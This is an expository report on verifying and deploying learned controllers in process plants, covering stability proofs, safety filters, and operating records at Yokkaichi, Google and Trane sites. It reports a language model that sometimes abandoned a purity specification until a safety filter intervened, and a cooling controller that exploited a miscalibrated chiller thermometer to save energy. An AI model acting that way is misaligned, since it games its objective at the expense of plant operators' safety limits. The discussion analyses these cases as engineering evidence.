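V acts as a distance from the target, and the third condition requires it to shrink at every step. With a steady inflow of 50, the tank's target level is 50, and V = (h − 50)² works. Each minute, the gap to the target shrinks to 90% of its size if the level is below 50 and to 80% if it is above, so V falls to 81% or 64% of its previous value.

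Often the third condition holds only in a limited region X. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a way to find starting states from which the plant is still certain to settle. The engineer takes all states with V below some number c, chosen so that they all lie inside X. Because a plant that moves in steps could leave X in a single step, c must also be smaller than any value of V that the plant could reach outside X in one step. V falls at every step, so the plant then stays among these states.

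With a varying inflow, the tank has no Lyapunov function of this kind. At a level of 50 and an inflow of 60, the level rises to 51 and V rises from 0 to 1. A barrier function asks for less: the plant has to stay safe but need not settle. It is a function B that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, with

B(x') ≥ (1 − γ)·B(x)

for every safe state and every permitted disturbance, where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. For the tank's lower limit, take B = h − 40, the margin above 40. In the worst case, with an inflow of 40, the next margin is 0.9B below a level of 50 and 0.8B + 1 above it. The condition holds with γ = 0.2, so the margin never shrinks by more than a fifth in a minute and can't become negative. The function B = 60 − h passes the same test for the upper limit.

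For larger plants, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V, with penalties for breaking the three conditions. *Hyperlyve* (2026) warns that such a network may meet the conditions at every sampled point but break them between points, so it needs a formal check. The check in *Hyperlyve* relies on a ReLU network being linear within each region where the same units are active. The tank controller has two such regions, one on each side of 50. The program divides the Lyapunov network into its regions and checks the conditions in each one, processing many regions at once. A network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active units. Most never occur, but the number that do can grow quickly with the size of the network and the number of state variables.

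### How large a network and plant the tools can handle

The yearly competition that compares falsification programs also has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Most had six outputs or fewer, but those for an aircraft collision-avoidance system had nine. The controlled systems were cars, aircraft, pendulums, spacecraft and small robots, and none was a process plant.

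| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | CORA proved it in 412 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 135 |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | All four tools proved it, CORA in 2 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller set of starting states |
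| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool proved it |

The drone had to reach a given height within five seconds, and its controller had three hidden layers of 64 units. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and treated each separately. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width.

The docking problem has a third as many state variables and simple plant equations, yet none of the tools tried on it could solve it. The spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear requirement. The starting states may also contribute, because in the worst corner of the permitted range the spacecraft starts less than 2% below its speed limit, so an enclosure only slightly too large will cross the limit. JuliaReach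 did find a proof when it halved the range of starting speeds. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure kept growing until it was too large to be useful.

An inconclusive result is not evidence of a fault. CORA's result was inconclusive for one double-pendulum controller that two other tools proved safe. The tools can also prove that a controller fails. Three of them found a starting state from which the airplane controller broke its requirement.

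One disagreement comes from timing. Three tools proved that the single-pendulum controller met its requirement, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation. The benchmark's controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Immrax can only analyse controllers that act continuously, so it analysed the same weights and pendulum with continuous control. An auditor should check that the proof uses the plant's control interval and accounts for any measurement delay.

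In the obstacle benchmark, CORA verified a network trained for robustness in less than 1% of the time it needed for an ordinary network of the same size. The robust training updated the weights from whole sets of states instead of single points. A plant owner who wants a proof should therefore tell the supplier before training begins.

Many process policies would fit within these limits on network size. A policy with six measurements and two layers of 64 units is no larger than those in the competition. The plant is harder to handle. A model of the Tennessee Eastman plant, for example, needs more state variables than the drone's 12. A process controller that acts every minute also takes 480 steps in an eight-hour shift, compared with 50 for the drone. The cart controller takes 500 steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that its frequent control steps make that benchmark difficult, because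 each step can enlarge the enclosure. Using an invariant set would avoid the long calculation, but requires finding one first.

Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed, and the list of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### Reactors, cooling towers and grinding mills

Published proofs that cover a learned controller and a reactor or column together are hard to find. *Formal verification of isothermal chemical reactors* (2025) covers only the plant. It uses a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to determine which states a reactor can reach, for example whether an outlet concentration can pass a given value. The proofs are symbolic, so their guarantee does not depend on which cases someone chose to simulate. The reactors are assumed to be isothermal (held at constant temperature), so the model excludes thermal runaway,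 the most serious hazard of many real reactors.

*Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (Lopez Miguel, 2023), an earlier study from the European physics laboratory CERN, covers only the controller. It checked a neural controller for a cooling tower directly in the code of its programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that would run it, and compared the results with those from two other tools. Checking the final code is useful because the PLC may round numbers differently from the computer used to train the network. In the tank example, the lowest possible next level was exactly at the limit of 40, so a rounding error in the seventh digit could invalidate the proof.

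The best example for a more complete process is a study in which the network only tunes ordinary control loops. In *Reinforcement learning based automatic tuning of PID controllers*, van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig (2025) simulated a grinding mill with three proportional-integral loops. These used the flow to the cyclone to control particle size, the water to the sump to control the sump level, and the ore feed to control how full the mill was. A learned policy chose two parameters for each loop and held all six constant during each test.

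To keep the policy from choosing an unstable combination, the Pretoria researchers used μ-analysis, a standard method for loops with uncertain parameters. They fixed a linear model of the plant and treated the six tuning parameters as uncertain, whereas engineers normally fix the controller and ask how far the plant can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. If the quantity μ stays below 1 at every frequency, no combination of parameters within the stated ranges can destabilise the modelled loop. Starting from a conventional tuning, the researchers found that all six parameters could be changed at once, each by a factor of up to about 2.5 in either direction. The gain of the particle-size loop, for instance, could lie between 6.48 and 41.35.

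Training then took place inside these ranges, with 10,000 tests on linear models and 500 on the full nonlinear simulation. None of the 500 nonlinear tests became unstable. The learned tuning reduced the squared tracking error by 43.5% for particle size and 29.1% for mill filling, compared with the conventional tuning.

The proof applies to the nonlinear mill only near the operating point at which the researchers derived the linear model, as they point out. It also holds the plant model fixed, so it does not cover changes in the plant. The researchers simulated ore that was 10% softer, but that tests only one case. The learned gain for the sump loop was about 85, close to its upper bound of 86.29. An auditor would also want the usual form of μ-analysis, with the learned tuning fixed and the plant uncertain.

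After training on linear models, the policy output almost the same six numbers at all three operating points, differing by at most 2%. An engineer could copy them into the loops and remove the network. Training produced a better tuning for this mill, but there is little reason to keep an opaque component running afterwards.

### Proving a filter instead of the controller

The stability proof for the mill holds for any policy that stays within the ranges, whatever its weights and however it was trained. A safety filter applies the same idea to a controller that moves the valves itself. The filter is a simple component that alters or blocks unsafe actions, and the auditor proves that the filter works without proving anything about the controller.

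In the tank, the filter has to keep the next level between 40 and 60 for every inflow between 40 and 60. Solving the tank equation for u gives

10h − 540 ≤ u ≤ 10h − 360

At a level of 42, the outflow may be at most 60. If a controller commands an outflow of 90, the filter reduces it to 60, and the level can't fall below 42 + 0.1(40 − 60) = 40. The proof takes two lines of algebra and remains valid after any retraining, but it assumes that the valve can deliver the permitted flows and that the level sensor is correct.

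Engineers have built filters in several ways. The Simplex architecture keeps a simple, trusted controller on standby and switches to it before the plant reaches a state from which the trusted controller could no longer recover. A shield has a list of permitted actions for each state, such as starting a pump, and replaces any action that is not on the list. A predictive filter calculates whether, after the proposed action, the plant could still reach a known safe state without breaking a limit. If it could not, the filter searches for a similar action after which it could.

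Barrier functions provide another kind of filter. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which concerns laboratories where AI systems choose and run experiments, describes a filter that makes the smallest change to the AI's proposed action needed to satisfy the barrier condition. This works only if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition, so designing the filter includes proving that the valves are strong enough to provide one.

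That proof becomes difficult for large plants. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that dynamic programming, the standard way to calculate a complete filter, does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. A neural-network filter can handle more, and it reduced violations in the study's robot simulations, but it has no formal guarantee. The study obtains a guarantee for a simulated car by checking that the car can still stop, since a stopped car is safe. Some process units have a similar state. A column usually cools down harmlessly once its steam and feed are shut off, but a reactor full of unreacted oxide does not become safe when its feed stops. A filter for the reactor would have to check that the cooling can remove the heat the oxide will still release.

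### What a filter costs

A filter has to act before the plant reaches its limit, so the plant loses the operating range between that point and the limit. Suppose a reactor must stay below 150 °C, the temperature can rise by 3 degrees between checks, and the trusted controller lets it rise another 5 degrees before it starts to fall. A Simplex switch then has to act at 142 °C. If the learned controller's extra profit came from running the reactor between 142 and 150 °C, the filter removes that profit.

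Designing the tank's filter involves a similar choice. At a level of 45, the filter above permits an outflow of up to 90, while one that enforces the barrier condition with γ = 0.2 permits only 50. The second filter acts earlier and more gently, but it also restricts the controller while the level is still 5 points above the limit.

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) measured how often a filter intervened on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the two products, and ordinary MPC moved the valves. Before each proposal took effect, the filter simulated the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's current state and checked nine constraints. If any failed, it kept the last accepted targets. This check does not prove that the constraints will hold, because it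 simulates only one future, in which the feed disturbance stays at its current value.

At two operating points where the language model sometimes abandoned the purity specification, the filter reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for plain linear MPC without the language model. The filter limited the damage but did not restore good control, whereas adding one line to the model's instructions reduced the behaviour from six of ten test runs to none.

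In a larger set of runs, the filter intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the purity specification lay exactly on a safety limit. At one operating point it blocked the first proposal every time, although the controller was behaving well. Rosenthal also counts 318 corrections of actively harmful proposals, so some interventions apparently belong to both groups. He concludes that engineers have to design the specification, the limits and the filter together. A plant that adds a filter to an existing controller should first check how close its normal targets are to the filter's limits, because operators who see many unnecessary interventions may ask to have the filter switched off.

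Switching off a safety filter can be dangerous if the controller has learned to depend on it. In the robot experiments of *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with an active filter performed well with the filter running and much worse without it. The filter had corrected every unsafe action during training, so training did little to teach the policy to avoid them. A policy trained with both the filter and a penalty for unsafe actions could reach its goal without the filter. An auditor should test the controller with the filter disabled, and the plant should return to conventional control if the filter fails.

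### Hazards missing from the filter

A filter can prevent only the hazards its designers specified, and the same is true of the simpler rule-based limits around a learned controller at a working plant. The tank filter provably keeps the level between 40 and 60, but at a level of 50 it would still let a controller swing the outflow between 0 and 100 every minute, which could upset the next unit downstream or wear out the valve.

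Rosenthal's column is a more serious example. The nine constraints cover purity, liquid levels, flows and valve limits. The model's 82 state variables are the composition and amount of liquid on each stage, in the condenser and in the reboiler. Pressure is not among them, so the filter could not detect rising pressure even if someone added a tenth constraint for pressure. On a real column, the high-pressure trip and the relief valve would have to respond.

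An auditor can use the hazard study to look for such omissions. For each hazard, the auditor checks whether the filter has a constraint for it, whether the filter's model contains the variables involved, and which sensor supplies them. If the filter and the learned controller read the same level sensor and it sticks at 50, the controller keeps the outflow at 50 and the filter accepts it. With an inflow of 40, the real level then falls by one point a minute and passes the lower limit of 40 after ten minutes.

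## Operating records of plants under learned control

Simulations and proofs depend on a model of the plant, which may omit sensor drift, heat exchanger fouling or changes in the weather. An operating record includes the effects of these conditions because it comes from the plant itself. At Yokkaichi in Japan, a reinforcement learning controller developed by Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, has set two valves on a distillation column since January 2022. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022.

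### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, the starting material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. It runs partly on steam and partly on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, reports Kanokogi, a general manager at Yokogawa, as saying that waste heat costs almost nothing but varies with the surroundings. Relying on it can put the product out of specification, while using bought energy instead loses the saving. Even a shower of rain can upset the balance. PID loops and model-based control had not solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

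ENEOS chose the column for this reason. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it worked well, so it looked for a process with frequent operator actions, a clear control objective, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. This is a sensible way to choose, but it means the learned controller did not have to outperform a well-tuned automatic one.

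The team trained the controller in a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) describes a plant model generated from design information, while Control Global describes a simulator built with actual plant data. Both accounts can be true if the engineers took the equations from the design and then fitted them to the data. The difference matters because a model based on design information alone represents a clean column with valves that work as specified.

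Training took about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. Engineers then ran the controller on past operating data to check its stability and its response to problems. They resumed training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. This rule is unusually strict, but Control Global gives no example of a rejected behaviour. Such a rule can lead engineers to reject a real improvement that nobody understands yet. It can also lead them to accept a faulty behaviour because it has a plausible explanation, as happened with the saliency maps for video games.

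For the next six months the controller ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommended valve setting and, if they accepted it, typed it into the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computer. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months would produce about 17,500 recommendations. The refusals would be the most useful part of the record for an auditor, because they show the states in which experienced operators disagreed with the controller. Neither company's account gives the number of refusals.

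The closed-loop run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended when a planned shutdown began. ENEOS had required a run of at least 30 days in the period before that shutdown. No operator took over during the run, and the column made no off-specification product. Rule-based limits restricted the controller's actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

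After the shutdown, the controller worked through a year in which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. The same controller remained in use even though staff had modified the plant during the shutdown. This is notable because the Electric Power Research Institute found that models used on coal-fired boilers often needed recalibration after equipment changes, but neither company says how large the modifications were. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no model-related problems.

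### The steam saving and who confirms it

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is only the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. The announcement does not say what share of the column's total steam this was. If it were, hypothetically, a quarter, the saving for the whole column would be 10%.

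The comparison is also between different periods, and the supply of waste heat, the feed and the production rate may all have changed between them. Any of these changes would alter the steam demand. ENEOS could separate their effects from the controller's by alternating days of manual and learned control, as a trial in two commercial cooling plants did.

Most of the articles about the column can be traced to Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, and ENEOS, which uses it. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, one of its vice presidents wrote the article in Chemical Processing, and another answered the questions in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). ENEOS's account is more informative than Yokogawa's, because ENEOS would bear the cost of bad butadiene and has kept the controller running. But ENEOS is also a partner in the project and announced the results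 jointly with Yokogawa.

Japan's economy ministry subsidised the test under an industrial safety programme, and Yokogawa told Hydrocarbon Processing that it had checked the controller against government guidelines on the reliability of AI. A list of worked examples for such guidelines, from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021), includes a Yokogawa and JSR case on optimising plant operation. The list cannot confirm the results of the closed-loop run because it dates from March 2021, ten months before the run. The peer-reviewed papers that Yokogawa cites describe tests of the algorithm on a simulated plant.

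### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology introduced the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). Vinyl acetate monomer is an ingredient of paints and adhesives.

Dynamic policy programming keeps the policy from changing too much in one round of learning. In simplified form, for each possible action a:

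new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(η × advantage of a)

The advantage is how much better an action seems than the alternatives, and η sets how much the probabilities change. Suppose a controller can close a valve, hold it or open it, each with a probability of one third, and opening seems better by 1. With η = 0.5, the probability of opening rises to 45% and the other two fall to 27% each. A greedier method would then always open the valve. The smaller change is safer when the estimate comes from only a few trials and may be wrong.

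A kernel measures how similar two states are, so that the algorithm can estimate the value of a new state from those it has already visited. A common kernel is

k(s, s') = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. A state at a distance of σ counts with a weight of 0.61, and one at 3σ with a weight of 0.01. Far from all the training states, such an estimate therefore has almost nothing behind it. An auditor with the training states could measure this distance during operation and use it to detect extrapolation.

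The factorial part deals with the number of possible actions. A plant with ten valves, each with five possible moves, has about 9.8 million combinations of moves but only 50 single moves. With two valves, as at Yokkaichi, there would be only 25 combinations, so the factorial part matters more on larger units.

The same group later replaced the kernel calculation with a faster approximation. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) reports that this version learned a stable policy on a commercial plant simulator and increased production. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), Zhu, Takami and colleagues made the method less sensitive to its settings, again working with the vinyl acetate process.

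A kernel policy can be as opaque as a neural network, since each action may result from a very large number of weighted similarities. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its reinforcement learning algorithm, FKDPP, but doesn't describe how the explanations are obtained. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop the algorithm, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The announcements about the butadiene column do not include the reward used there, so outsiders can't check which goals the controller might be sacrificing for others.

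### The gas plant at Fadhili

Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP controllers together run the unit that removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas. In this unit, an amine solution absorbs both gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution.

Yokogawa (2025) describes a three-phase rollout that brought successive sections of the unit under learned control until the controllers ran the core process. Engineers first trained and evaluated the controllers in a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and behaviour near the operating limits. A phased rollout limits the damage from an early mistake and makes its cause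 easier to find. However, the earlier sections need new tests at each phase, because their controllers' operating conditions change when a neighbouring section switches from conventional to learned control.

In Yokogawa's initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15%, power use fell by about 5%, and operators had to intervene much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. The announcement does not include a baseline, a measurement period or the sulphur content of the treated gas. The savings mean little without the sulphur content over the same period, because a plant can also save amine and steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly, which leaves more hydrogen sulphide, a poison, in the gas.

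### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres provide an earlier record with more detail about the checks on each action. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind began using a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that these recommendations saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could act by itself, whereas the boiler optimisers that stayed in advisory mode had ended up switched off.

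Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that runs in closed loop. Every five minutes it does the following:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions.
3. It drops the actions for which its confidence is low.
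4. From those that satisfy the operators' safety constraints, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The control system at the data centre checks this action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

If the plant breaks a constraint anyway, the control system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the cooling to conventional rules at any time. The two checks protect against a mistake in either set of constraints or a fault in the link from the cloud. Like the tank filter, they would not detect a false reading from a sensor that both use.

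Google's design is closer to Pavilion's polymer controllers than to FKDPP, because the networks make predictions and an optimiser selects the control actions. Google also narrowed the system's operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. The improvement over past performance was 12% at the start and about 30% after nine months.

Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was surprised to see the system produce colder water than usual in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. He took this to mean that it had learned to take advantage of winter conditions. The physics supports this explanation, but a system that always set the water temperature as low as it could would look the same, because winter is the only time very cold water takes little energy to produce. A perturbation test on the outdoor temperature would distinguish the two explanations.

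### A trial on alternate days

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar algorithm with Trane, a supplier of building control systems, in two cooling plants. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report the savings and much of what went wrong.

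For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each switch between controllers and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, although engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. These savings are smaller than those at Yokkaichi or in Google's data centres, but they come from a much better comparison. The learned controller saved less in hot weather, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

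The most instructive fault was that the neural networks' predictions of energy use, though accurate, often did not depend on the control actions at all. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so its records contained little variation in the settings, and the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. The same weakness found in the invented two-equation process therefore also occurred in a real plant.

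Luo and colleagues detected it by perturbing the settings and comparing each predicted effect with what engineers expected. They turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score to decide whether to deploy a new model. Choosing fewer inputs helped, and so did training only on data from the learned controller's own operation, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much. To collect varied data, the controller made an exploratory choice 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day.

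The researchers also found a strategy that depended on a faulty sensor. The water supply had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), but the thermometer inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one. The controller learned to set this chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main thermometer. The researchers count this as an improvement, and it saved energy. But when a technician corrects the chiller's thermometer, the same setting produces water at 47 °F until the controller adapts. If the main thermometer is wrong instead, the water is already too warm. Staff therefore need to announce when they recalibrate a sensor, even though this is normally harmless.

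The learned controller mostly kept within its constraints and broke them about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some constraints were too tight for either to meet. If the learned controller exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, the building automatically returned to the rule-based controller, and someone at Trane had to switch the learned one back on. Luo and colleagues describe these returns to rule-based control but do not say how many there were. They also retrained the networks every day, so the trial's record covers many different controllers.

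### Recommendations at Evonik

The chemical company Evonik has so far left the final decision to its operators. Its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno separates 1-butene, a raw material for plastics, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. According to Evonik, engineers checked a physical simulation against operating data, used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios, and trained fast models to reproduce the results. A dashboard at the sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, now shows the most efficient settings within seconds.

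In a paper that Chemical Processing covered in November 2026, Evonik's researchers reported that daily steam use in the 1-butene distillation fell by 6% on average after the dashboard arrived in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This is again a comparison of two periods, but it appeared in a scientific journal.

An auditor can test such a model more directly than a policy like the one at Yokkaichi, because the slow simulation gives the answer that the fast model should reproduce at any operating point. The remaining risk is that both are wrong about the plant. Operators may notice this if they form their own view before reading the recommendation. Evonik is also developing a way to transfer results to the control system automatically, which would remove this check.

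### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate λ. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is then

e^(−λn)

A clean record of length n rules out, at 95% confidence, any event rate λ for which the probability of such a record is below 5%. Setting that probability, e^(−λn), equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

| Hours without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
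|---|---|
| 840 (the 35-day run) | 31 a year |
| 35,000 (four years) | 0.75 a year |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

The bound of 31 failures a year is high because 35 days are too short to rule out even very frequent failures, and it is not an estimate of how often the column's controller fails. A controller that fails once a year on average has a 91% chance of running for 35 days without a failure, but only a 2% chance of running for four years without one. The longer record is therefore far more valuable, although it contains at most 35,000 hours of operation because the column also stopped for maintenance.

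The lowest failure rate that assessors normally accept for an ordinary control system is 1 in 100,000 hours. It would take one column 34 years to show a rate below that. Thirty-four columns could do it in one year if they all ran the same controller under comparable conditions. But a flaw in that controller might then appear at several plants during the same cold spell, so the failures would not be independent.

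The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. A fixed controller fails under particular conditions, and 840 hours in January and February don't show how it performs in a hot August. The following year of operation included the summer. The first run may have been a hard test in one respect, because a column is often dirtiest just before a maintenance shutdown.

The definition of a failure also differs between the two records. ENEOS reported no takeover and no off-specification product during the 35 days, which anyone with the plant's logs could check. Sakura reported no model-related problems during the four years, but someone had to judge which problems were related to the model. If a reviewer reclassified one event as model-related, the upper bound would rise from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

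### Why the record is selective

All the controllers described here worked behind limits, alarms or human review, so a clean record reflects the controller and these safeguards together. Suppose a learned controller outputs a dangerous valve position once a month, and a rule-based limit blocks 99 of every 100 such commands. A harmful command then gets through about once in eight years, and the plant has a 62% chance of a clean record over four years. The limit's log for those four years would contain about 48 blocked commands. An auditor should ask for this log, along with the hours in closed loop and the times when operators switched the controller off.

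The processes are not a random sample. ENEOS picked a column with good data and a clear objective. That column's record is good evidence about similar columns, but much weaker evidence about a reactor that can run away.

Publication also biases the record toward runs without failures. If 20 plants each tried a controller for 35 days, and each controller failed five times a year on average, about 12 of the runs would have no failures by chance. Those runs are the most likely to appear in a press release. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls the evidence on real-world deployments narrower than the evidence on the methods themselves.

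Yokogawa's announcements and Control Global's report mention no accident, withdrawal or failed trial. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the companies had little reason to publicise one. Luo and colleagues reported more trouble from two three-month trials than Yokogawa and ENEOS did from four years of operation. The controllers may differ in quality, but the documents also differ, because Luo and colleagues wrote theirs partly to warn other researchers about the difficulties.

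A plant that returns to conventional control may leave no public record of the change. Without answers from the utilities, the survey of boiler optimisers would not have found that more than half had stopped running. A similar survey of learned controllers would need a list of every installation, including abandoned ones, with the hours each ran in closed loop and, for those that stopped, the reason.

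### Operators' manual skill

If the learned controller in one of Trane's buildings fails, another automatic controller takes over. That controller ran the plant every second day during the trial. At Yokkaichi, operators can return to conventional operation, but that used to mean adjusting these two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on people who can still do this.

Operators now get little practice. One adjustment every 15 minutes makes 96 a day, or about 140,000 in four years if the column never stopped. Yokogawa's Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the work had required manual intervention around the clock and that operators no longer needed to do anything. He presented this as a benefit, and a lighter workload may well prevent mistakes. ENEOS was already short of experienced staff before the controller arrived. Its managers cite the retirement of skilled staff as a reason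 for the project. In 2022 Kanokogi said that people were still very important when disturbances occurred, and that new staff took time to learn such work.

These statements give good reason to expect a loss of skill, but no published account compares how well operators controlled the column by hand before and after 2022. Six months in advisory mode may not have preserved the skill, because typing in a recommended setting is different from deciding what it should be.

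ENEOS could measure the loss of manual skill with its simulator. Each shift would run the simulated column through a sudden rainstorm with the controller switched off, and an instructor would record how long the level took to settle, how much product missed its specification and how much steam the shift used. Plant records from before 2022 provide a baseline. If a shift whose members joined after 2022 can't hold the level, the plant needs more training or an automatic fallback before it can rely on switching the controller off.

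## What assessors and regulators accept as evidence

The owner of a learned controller may have to convince outsiders, such as a safety assessor or a regulator, that the plant is safe to run with it. Assessors began working out how to judge neural networks in the 1990s. They still have no agreed test for a learned controller, but they have firm rules about how much a plant may rely on one.

### The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines

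Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, developed guidelines with Aston University so that people trained to assess ordinary software could also assess neural networks. *Practical assessment of neural network applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) describes the guidelines and two trials. The assessor checks both that the developers worked in a planned and controlled way and that the network passed its tests and meets its specification, because neither check is enough on its own.

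The guidelines compare the training software to a compiler. The software is small and the same for every application, so an assessor can check it by ordinary methods. The data and the trained weights contain everything specific to one application. Developers therefore have to control the data as strictly as any other project document, and record the random numbers used in training so that someone else can repeat the training. For a controller trained in a simulator, the same rule would cover the simulator version and the reward.

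The first trial was of Questar, a medical product that reads the brain's electrical activity during sleep and rates wakefulness every second. It analysed a night's recording in ten seconds, which took about an hour by hand. The assessors praised the testing, which included 7,200 samples, but found that the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked doctors how serious each kind of error would be. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the working system did not check for such data.

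The second trial examined an early prototype for a car engine. Its network was meant to replace interpolation between values in the tables that set ignition timing and fuel injection. The assessors found that the performance requirements were incomplete and the objectives had not been ranked by priority. A learned controller has the same weakness if nobody has justified the weights in its reward.

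Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors can check a methodically developed and properly tested network about as effectively as they can check conventional software. Two trials are weak evidence for this, especially as one of the projects was Aston's own, and nobody compared the assessors' findings with later failures. The guidelines also cover only networks trained on examples with known answers. Nabney and colleagues left closed-loop controllers to later work because their training is different and raises questions of stability. Paven (1996), an Aston thesis on the same guidelines, excluded networks with internal memory, such as the one in the compressed-air policy.

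### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

In 2001 Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Citing this review, Kurd and Kelly (2003) report in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that networks in safety-critical applications had been limited to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. That claim is too broad if it covers ordinary process control, where networks were already moving valves at polymer plants and power stations. Those plants had separate protection systems and did not depend on the network for safety.

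A safety argument, or safety case, states a claim about a system and links it to evidence. In Kurd and Kelly's argument, the main claim is that a network is acceptably safe for a specified function, and the network must meet four criteria.

**Correct function.** The network has to compute the function its designers intended, or a part of that function whose hazards they have dealt with. Kurd and Kelly ask for an analysis of the network's internal structure because they do not consider tests of inputs and outputs sufficient. Perturbation tests would therefore not satisfy them. This is the hardest criterion for a learned controller to meet, because nobody has written down the correct valve position for each state and the reward only ranks the results.

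**Predictable and repeatable behaviour.** A network that continues to learn must not lose or spoil what it already does correctly. Kurd and Kelly suggest allowing learning during development but not in service. A policy with frozen weights and no internal memory repeats the same action whenever it receives the same input. The controllers in Trane's cooling plants, which engineers retrained every day, would need a separate argument that each new version is safe.

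**Tolerance of faulty inputs.** The network has to detect and suppress faulty inputs, or keep its output safe despite them. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional for some applications. They define a fault as an input outside a specified set, which is too narrow for a process plant because a stuck level sensor can still give a reading inside that set. Only a second sensor or a mass balance would reveal the fault.

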